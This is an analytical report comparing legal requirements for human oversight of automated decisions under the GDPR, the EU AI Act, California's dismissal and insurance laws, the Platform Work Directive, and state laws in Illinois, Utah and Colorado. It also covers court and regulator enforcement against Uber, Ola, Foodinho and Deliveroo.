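Suppose the program rejects 480 of the 500 applicants by itself, while a trained recruiter watches a dashboard and can reverse any rejection. This could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, the 480 rejections would probably be solely automated decisions, and the employer would need to qualify for one of that article's exceptions. Both laws apply because the AI Act does not change the GDPR's rules.

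Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by their causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent or change its output. The practical difference may look small. A recruiter is in the loop if software sends rejections only after the recruiter approves them, and on the loop if it sends them unless the recruiter objects within an hour.

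Lawyers widely interpret Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to approve a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. Apart from the two-person check, then, the AI Act does not require a human to take each decision.

There is a good argument that this duty can protect people better than a compulsory signature. A clerk who confirms 480 rejections without reading them meets a signature requirement but helps nobody. A competent recruiter who reads only the 30 oddest rejections, and has the authority to reverse them, may save several candidates from being wrongly rejected.

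The argument is strongest against a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, since regulators already don't count an inattentive clerk's sign-off as meaningful human involvement. The Act's clearer advantage is that it covers systems that only advise a human. Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the GDPR rule for leaving these out. The Act also requires providers to prepare for oversight before anyone has been harmed. The GDPR rule, however, applies in every sector and often lets the affected person demand a human review.

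How much a switch protects a candidate also depends on when the overseer can use it. A recruiter who can hold back rejections before they go out can help those candidates, while one who audits the logs each week mostly helps later applicants. Baum and Laux also describe overseers who set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the program to reject anyone because of a career break. They suggest this may still work for AI agents that act too fast or on too large a scale for people to correct in real time.

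Some employers will give one recruiter both jobs, approving individual rejections and watching for faults in the program. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. A recruiter who works with the program can come to judge candidates by its scores rather than independently, which makes it harder to notice when the scores are wrong.

If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, a stop switch is a weaker safeguard than requiring a human to approve each decision. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have much of their influence because institutions cannot run without them, but a process with a human only on the loop can. Rejections would stop if the recruiters who must approve each one walked out, but would continue if the recruiter who walked out was only monitoring them on a dashboard. The employer would then be breaking the law, but a regulator would have to step in to stop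 the rejections.

### How anyone could test for effective oversight

The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it sets no threshold for this, such as what share of errors an overseer should catch, or how quickly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments.

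An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the recruiter has had adequate training and a warning about automation bias. Such an audit is cheap and familiar from other kinds of product regulation. But an employer could meet every item on the list and still have a recruiter who never catches a mistake. The list could also keep growing, since an auditor might add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

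An experiment would measure what recruiters do. The software firm could plant 50 wrongly scored applications among 1,000 real ones, have recruiters review them for a week, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct scores they override. It could then try different explanations or working conditions and keep whichever gave the best results.

Such studies need expertise in psychology and research methods that small firms rarely have. The results may not apply to other employers, and nobody has settled whether a firm must repeat the study after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

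Even a well-funded experiment needs a correct answer to compare the recruiter's decisions with. An experimenter can plant a CV that the program has obviously misread, but people disagree about whether a program treats older applicants fairly, and the definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify what it had done afterwards. Uncertainty about what the law requires could also discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

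Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic. He argues that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could really step in, and that the ability to do so decays when the system works well. The first claim goes too far, because an experiment can measure this ability, though doing so takes resources. The second is a more serious problem, because an overseer whose program almost never errs gets little practice. A test that the recruiter passed last year may therefore be weak evidence of their ability now.

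Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a promise to pay for failures would be better evidence than a certificate. Suppose a recruitment agency assures an employer that capable recruiters oversee its software. If a failure would cost the employer €10,000 and the employer could prove it only half the time, the agency would have to promise at least €20,000 to cover the loss on average. In general, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the probability of proving the failure. The agency also needs enough capital to make the promise credible, and courts must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss.

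Such a promise would be informative because an agency without capable recruiters would find it expensive. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as an interest that justifies the larger payment. The contract would also compensate only the employer, so a wrongly rejected candidate would get nothing.

### The unfinished standards

Technical standards may settle much of what "effective" means. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment, so the maker of the CV-screening program would check its own compliance.

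In 2025 Langer and colleagues listed two relevant projects as still in development: a trustworthiness framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. In July 2026 EU legislators cited delays to the European standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Outsiders also have trouble following the work, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission is also preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the duties of deployers, which could make the test more concrete.

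### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The legislators blamed the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86.

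The Omnibus also narrows the oversight duty for regulated products. Software that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

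The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the delay covers only the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets the duties of providers and deployers. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a listed system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A candidate who asked for an explanation today would probably be told that the right does not yet cover the decision.

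No regulator has therefore enforced Article 14, and evidence of how it works in practice will be slow to arrive even after the rules start. A system already on the market on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual copy, so if the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the program to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. Regular updates may well end the exemption, but the firm would have a reason to argue that none was significant.

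## Laws that require a human for dismissals, medical decisions and platform work

The AI Act requires companies to have someone who can step in, but it does not require that person to look at any particular case. Several recent laws each cover one kind of decision, such as firing an employee or refusing to pay for surgery, and require a person to perform a task before the decision takes effect or after someone complains. The work involved ranges from substantial to very little.

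### Dismissals under California's SB 947

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026).

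The law covers more than AI. According to the enacted text on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page, it applies to any process that is derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, produces a simplified output such as a score, and assists or replaces human judgment in ways that materially affect people. It exempts spam filters, calculators and databases.

Suppose a warehouse's software tracks how long each picker's scanner sits idle, and recommends firing one picker for too much idle time. If the warehouse relies solely on the recommendation, it breaks the law. If it relies "primarily" on the recommendation, it must have a human corroborate the decision and must notify the picker. If the recommendation is only one of several considerations, the law requires neither.

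The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so a warehouse that also had a poor appraisal on file could say the appraisal was its main reason. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause covers only systems used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissals, apparently because of careless editing. An employer could therefore argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it fires someone, although a court might well treat dismissal as discipline.

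The law lets the reviewer corroborate the output of an automated decision system (ADS) without independent evidence. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, so they could open the scanner log, confirm that it shows forty idle minutes, and stop there, even though the log would not show that a supervisor had sent the picker to clean up a spill.

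The law lists better evidence that the reviewer may consult, including personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but does not require its use. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing from CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, says a manager will need to review all of it, which is prudent advice but goes beyond the law.

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it. This gives a conscientious reviewer some power, since a log that omits the spill is incomplete. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the picker. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's authority or competence, unlike the European test of meaningful involvement.

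SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, compares California's new rule to Amazon's defence of its warehouse software. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", and the company later said that supervisors could override it. The comparison is slightly unfair because Amazon's supervisors could choose whether to step in, whereas California requires an employer that relies primarily on software to have someone check the case before using the output. But the post is right that checking a system's conclusion against its own data will rarely reveal what it failed to record.

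When the employer fires the picker, it must also send a separate notice in plain language. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result, and must name someone to contact. The picker can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the system used, but has no right to a second review.

The picker also cannot sue under the law, because only the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The civil penalty is $500 per violation. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. At one violation per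 dismissal, penalties for 300 dismissals would total $150,000, which might pay for one or two full-time reviewers. The authorities can also seek injunctions and punitive damages, so the law's deterrent effect will depend on how often they bring cases.

A union can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement, provided the agreement sets wages and working conditions and protects employees from algorithmic management. Negotiating those protections could give workers a stronger check than a reviewer the employer picks. The union could also trade the waiver for higher pay.

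### How the reviewer's task shrank

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt. The legislature passed the first, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. According to LexBlog, SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to look at the system's output and other relevant information.

In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analysis, Newsom objected that the bill would have made employers give notice of "even the most innocuous tools" and stopped them from using customer ratings as the main input to a system. He also thought forthcoming privacy regulations "partially covered" the problem, according to Mintz's *California Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025). Little of the message concerned the reviewer.

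McNerney's new bill dropped the duty to tell employees and job applicants in advance about automated systems. An employee may therefore learn that software is judging them only after it has led to their dismissal. But the new bill's human review requirement was initially stricter than SB 7's. According to the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis, the April 2026 draft required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" even when a system's output only assisted a decision to discipline or fire someone.

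By early June the bill required the investigation only if the employer relied primarily on the system. That draft still covered independent contractors, limited the use of customer ratings and let workers sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysis. The 16 June version no longer limited the use of ratings or let workers sue.

The last round of amendments weakened the reviewer's role the most. Legislators replaced the independent investigation with the duty to corroborate, and removed contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts from the bill. They also allowed the labor commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it. In return, employees got the clause that puts the burden of proof on the employer. Under the June draft, the warehouse's reviewer would have had to investigate the idle minutes independently, with a fair chance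 of hearing about the spill.

A coalition of business groups had argued that the bill would expose even small employers to costly litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias in decisions. Litigation is much less of a concern now that employees can't sue. The point about bias has some merit, because a supervisor's judgment can be as biased as a score, and the law places no check on supervisors who fire people without software.

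It is also unclear how many dismissals the law will affect. Its union supporters cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12 per cent of all managers, let it make final decisions alone. If this commercial survey is accurate, most managers who use such tools already take some part in the decision, so the law's effect will depend largely on how courts interpret "primarily".

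### Account suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

SB 947 covers only employees, and app companies in California generally treat their drivers as contractors, so the bill would not help a ride-hailing driver whose account is blocked by a fraud detector. Uber and Lyft opposed the bill, as did dozens of business associations. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects app workers from automated suspension even if they are self-employed.

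Article 10 requires a human to make every decision that suspends someone or is equally harmful, whereas California's reviewer only has to find support for a decision that the software has proposed. A company also can't avoid the duty under Article 10, as it could under California's rule, by claiming that it relied on the software only a little.

The second difference may be small in practice, because the directive doesn't list the evidence that the decision-maker must consider. However, the directive makes data protection authorities responsible for enforcing these articles, and they already reject token human involvement under the GDPR and will probably apply a similar test. They can also impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling, which for a large company is far higher than California's $500.

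Article 10 also requires companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to evaluate the effects on workers at least every two years. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection is unusual and directly relevant to the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which human staff matter because they can refuse. However, it is unclear whether the protection covers an employee whose only task is to approve suspensions.

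Software can make other important decisions, such as refusing to pay for a completed trip, before a human reviews them. Article 11 then gives the worker an explanation, a review on request, and a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas gives some support for involving a human before a suspension, and not only afterwards. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The figures are self-reported and come from outside Europe, but they suggest that many suspensions turn out to be unjustified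 when reviewed, after the worker has already lost income.

### Who had adopted the directive by the deadline

All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania.

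About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. The main provisions of the Czech bill were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli list Germany and Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft, and report that France's labour minister had said the country would be late. On 25 September, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, protested against the delay there and asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026).

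The delay matters because about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country has adopted it into national law. A driver in Berlin whose account Uber blocks cannot yet rely on Article 10 against the company. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, but it has exceptions, and people disagree about what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. The Commission can take late countries to the EU Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late, but these cases take years.

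Stawiska reports that unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws when they adopt the directive.

### Insurers' denials and AI therapy

Medical laws can specify more precisely who the human must be, because states already license doctors and therapists. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

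The law also requires the professional to consider, among other things, the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If an insurer's software recommends refusing a spinal operation because most patients with similar codes recover without one, the physician has to look at this patient's scans and earlier treatments. Merely confirming that the software had read the codes correctly would not be enough to deny the surgery, though it would be close to what California requires for dismissals.

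Even before SB 1120, California allowed only licensed professionals to deny requests for care on medical grounds. The law mainly clarified that this still applies when insurers use software, and it added rules for the software itself, which must not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. The requirement for a licensed professional covers decisions that go against the patient, so insurers have more freedom to automate approvals. This is sensible if the aim is to protect patients, and it also means that an insurer needs fewer physicians as its software approves more requests.

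State regulators enforce the law, and patients can ask for an independent medical review of a denial. But a licensed doctor may still not review a case carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at one large insurer had signed denials without opening the patients' files.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bans offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan, but a therapist must review and approve it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. The state's professional regulator can impose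 penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

This is a reserved-task rule, like laws that set the crew of a train or a cockpit. A human has to do the work, not just check it, so the rule preserves demand for therapists however good the software becomes. That is also the best argument against the rule, because someone who can't afford a therapist, or faces a three-month wait for one, may end up with no help. Others will turn to general chatbots, which are harder to restrict under the law because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company can therefore keep offering emotional support to people in Illinois if it describes the product carefully.

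### Utah's shrinking physician review

Utah is moving in the opposite direction. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began there in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients who have not seen a doctor, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin products.

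For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, the AI's decisions take effect first and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample, so a doctor may never look at some patients' cases.

The design uses human review to gather evidence about the software, and the state can reduce the review as evidence accumulates. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule that the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. After 500 such cases the limit would be 0.6 per cent, which may be low enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

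For catching errors, this design is better than a permanent duty to sign every prescription, because it puts physicians' time where the uncertainty is greatest. But the pilot also schedules most of the physicians' removal in advance, which should concern anyone who wants mandates to keep people indispensable.

### Colorado's right of appeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act provided for human review only after a decision. It covered high-risk systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. A person who received an adverse decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

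The right never took effect in that form. The legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law appears to keep human review of adverse decisions, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. This is weaker than the old standard, "technically feasible", which left a lender little room to refuse because it can nearly always have someone reread an application. As automated decisions become cheaper, lenders will tend to have a stronger case that paying someone to reread 10,000 applications is not commercially reasonable.

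The laws compare as follows, with Colorado's entry based on the replacement law.

| Law | Who must act | When | On what evidence | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Any human the employer directs | Before the employer uses an output it primarily relies on to discipline or fire | The system's own data or other relevant information | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors |
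| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A human at the company | Before a suspension, restriction or termination | Not specified | Data protection authorities; workers can also seek redress |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The company, through human review | After the worker requests it | Not specified, but the reply must give adequate reasons | Data protection authorities; workers can also seek redress |
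| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before an insurer denies, delays or modifies care as medically unnecessary | The provider's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | State insurance and health plan regulators |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed therapist | Throughout therapy, and before using an AI treatment plan | The therapist's professional judgment | State professional regulator |
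| Utah acne pilot | A physician | Before each prescription for 100 patients, afterwards up to the 500th, then in weekly samples | The AI's prescribing decisions | The state, through its approval of the pilot |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A human reviewer, where commercially reasonable | After an adverse decision, on request | Not settled in practice | Attorney general |

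## What courts and regulators have enforced

Most of the laws described so far are too new to have produced any cases. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and its predecessor dates from 1995, so nearly all the evidence about enforcement comes from these two rules.

### From a dormant rule to some seventy cases

The 1995 rule had little practical effect. Regulators and courts "only scarcely" enforced it, according to a study by Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, extracted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*. Many legal scholars expected the GDPR's version to remain a dead letter too. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that they were among them.

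Cases became more common after 2018. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) draws on more than 70 of them, from 18 countries in the European Economic Area as well as the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Article 22 was enforced less often than this total suggests, because only 19 of the cases are court rulings, about one per country, and the rest include opinions and general guidance that penalised nobody.

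Many of the cases were also decided under other parts of the GDPR. Schools in France and Sweden had to stop using facial recognition on their pupils because they had no lawful ground for it, so nobody needed to decide whether a machine was making decisions. Hungary's regulator fined a bank more than €650,000 over software that analysed customers' emotions, but did not apply Article 22 because the results only informed what the bank's staff did next.

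Where Article 22 did matter, courts and regulators applied more thorough tests over time and began to examine a company's structure, reporting lines and staff training before accepting that a human had taken part. In almost every case where regulators found an automated process unlawful, they went beyond fines and ordered the organisation to stop a practice, delete data or stop collecting it.

Much of the more recent enforcement concerns credit checks, as expected after the SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring, a German court order two months later that made SCHUFA explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The most detailed examination of a human reviewer's work, however, came from a dispute about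 taxi drivers.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. With the support of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Other drivers brought two related cases there, against Uber and its rival Ola, to find out how the companies' software managed them.

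The four drivers lost in March 2021. Uber told the district court that its software only signalled possible fraud and that employees on its Operational Risk team made the decision. The drivers did not contest this, and Gellert and colleagues explain that a Dutch civil court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that humans had made the decision, and it did not examine what they had done.

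Ola's system deducted money from drivers for trips it classed as invalid. In a case brought by drivers, a court treated these deductions as fully automated and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. This was probably the first time a European court had enforced a right to such an explanation under the GDPR.

In a separate judgment the same spring, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The judgment is weak evidence about human review because Uber did not appear in the case, so the judges heard only the drivers' side.

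The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three original cases on 4 April 2023. This time the drivers disputed that anyone had really reviewed their cases, and Uber had to support its account. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's claim that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of the risk team then examined the case. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond what the software provided before confirming fraud. As written, this requirement is stricter than California's SB 947, which lets a reviewer rely on the software's own data.

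For three of the four drivers, the court concluded that Uber's human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated and Uber had breached Article 22. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the result, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Kraków had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also lacked examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

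The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found that this made real human involvement plausible.

All four cases involved the same company and, by its own account, the same procedure. The difference was whether the company had talked to the driver. A reviewer who does so may learn something missing from the software's data, such as why the driver took a detour, and the conversation also gives the company evidence to show a judge. But a company could hold a five-minute call and ignore the answers. The override rate, here the share of fraud signals that the team rejected, would be better evidence of whether the reviewers influenced decisions.

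The case also depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. Drivers would nearly always lose if they had to prove that a human review was only a formality, whereas Uber could have produced its records if they helped its case.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court "did not recognise the robust processes we have in place", and pointed out that the ruling concerned a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. That fairly describes the ruling's legal reach, since the court assessed the evidence about individual drivers and did not find that every review by the risk team was worthless.

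### What the companies had to explain

The two related rulings covered decisions made without a human reviewer. The court found that Uber's systems for assigning trips and setting fares, and Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles, could fall under Article 22. It reasoned that Uber's pricing applies to every passenger a driver carries, so the pricing decisions together determine the driver's income, even if a single fare has little effect.

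Uber and Ola had to tell drivers which factors the software considered and roughly how much weight each had. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, the court held that withholding everything was disproportionate because the companies could give a partial explanation.

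Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Austria's regulator had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though a human was involved. Under the Dutch reading, a company owes the driver less information if a person genuinely decides after seeing an algorithm's recommendation than if the algorithm decides alone. This gives companies a reason to employ real reviewers, which helps if the aim is to keep people involved, but the driver may then learn nothing about a recommendation that the reviewer almost always follows.

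The drivers did not get their explanations quickly after winning in court. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. At that daily rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

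### The French complaint and the 2026 fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 followed a complaint on behalf of a different group of drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL for 171 drivers, and expanded the complaint in 2021. The case moved to the Dutch authority because, under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters leads the investigation.

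The complaint covered several subjects, and the authority dealt with automated decisions last. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. In a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. By then the complaint was about six years old, and some of the conduct dated back eight years.

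The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, suspended others because of low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber had also not told drivers enough about the decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

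The Amsterdam case, in which Uber at least had a risk team, largely concerned a later stage than this one, so the two may not conflict. The court examined permanent closures for fraud, which came after the team's review. The authority penalised immediate, temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

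Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently closed an account for fraud without human review, and that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Sterling reports that Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports instead that Uber "no longer" does so, which would imply that it once did. The appeal will have to settle this factual dispute.

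Uber adds that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, the other ground. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which therefore overstates the fine per affected driver. The authority also bases fines on turnover so that they deter large companies. This fine is 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, a little under half the legal maximum of 4 per cent.

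It is more useful to compare the fine with the cost of obeying the law. If a reviewer costs a company €50,000 a year, the fine would pay for one reviewer for about 16,500 years. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a fine in a given year would justify spending €8.25 million to avoid it, enough to pay 165 reviewers. But the fine would deter companies this strongly only if it stands.

Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. It is also still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled by courts or was still being contested.

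In a collective action against Uber, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International argues that the company's automated fares and trip assignments breach Article 22. It seeks an end to both practices and compensation for drivers in seven countries. According to the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the consultancy Oxera provisionally estimated that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

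These are one side's claims. Requiring a human decision would be harder for fares than for deactivations, because Uber could pay people to check every suspension but could hardly pay someone to set the fare for every trip while a passenger waits. If the foundation wins, Uber would probably have to switch to simpler pricing, such as a published rate per kilometre, or persuade a court that one of the exceptions to the ban applies, and neither would put a human in charge of fares.

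### Foodinho and Deliveroo in Italy

In June 2021, five years before the Dutch fine, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery app Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored each of its roughly 19,000 riders on factors such as customer feedback and work at busy times. Riders with high scores could choose their shifts first, so those with low scores could end up with few hours or none.

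The Garante accepted that automation could be necessary for the riders' contracts and did not require a person to allocate shifts. But it found that Foodinho lacked the safeguards the law requires in such cases. Riders had no proper way to reach a human, give their view or contest a decision. The Garante ordered Foodinho to provide ways to do so, check that its data and results were accurate, and prevent customer ratings from leading to discrimination. It gave the company 60 days to begin correcting the violations and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

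A month later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over how it managed about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo had also given some riders earlier access to shifts based on their record, including whether they turned up for booked shifts and worked at peak times. The Garante ordered similar changes, including regular checks on the algorithm and measures to let riders obtain human intervention.

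By then Deliveroo had abandoned the booking system, in November 2020. The following month, in a case brought by trade unions, a court in Bologna held that the system had discriminated against riders because it treated those who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as those who simply did not turn up. A human manager could have made that distinction, but might also have punished the strikers on purpose.

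The Italian orders were more specific than the Dutch fine about what a company must change, but they required less human involvement. A person looks at a rider's case only if the rider asks, and software still allocates the work.

Foodinho's later record suggests that even this was hard to enforce. After a 26-year-old rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022, the company's system sent an automatic message closing his account for failing to comply with its terms. The Garante investigated and in November 2024 fined Foodinho another €5 million. It found, among other violations, that the company was still using automated scoring and order assignment without adequate safeguards, including the right to human intervention. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and prohibited it from processing riders' biometric data for facial recognition.

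### Penalties for an empty review

None of these fines punished a company for using a reviewer who merely approved whatever the software proposed. The Dutch authority found no human at all in the decisions it penalised, and the Garante found no adequate way to reach one. The clearest finding that an existing review was a mere formality came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in a case the drivers had to bring themselves.

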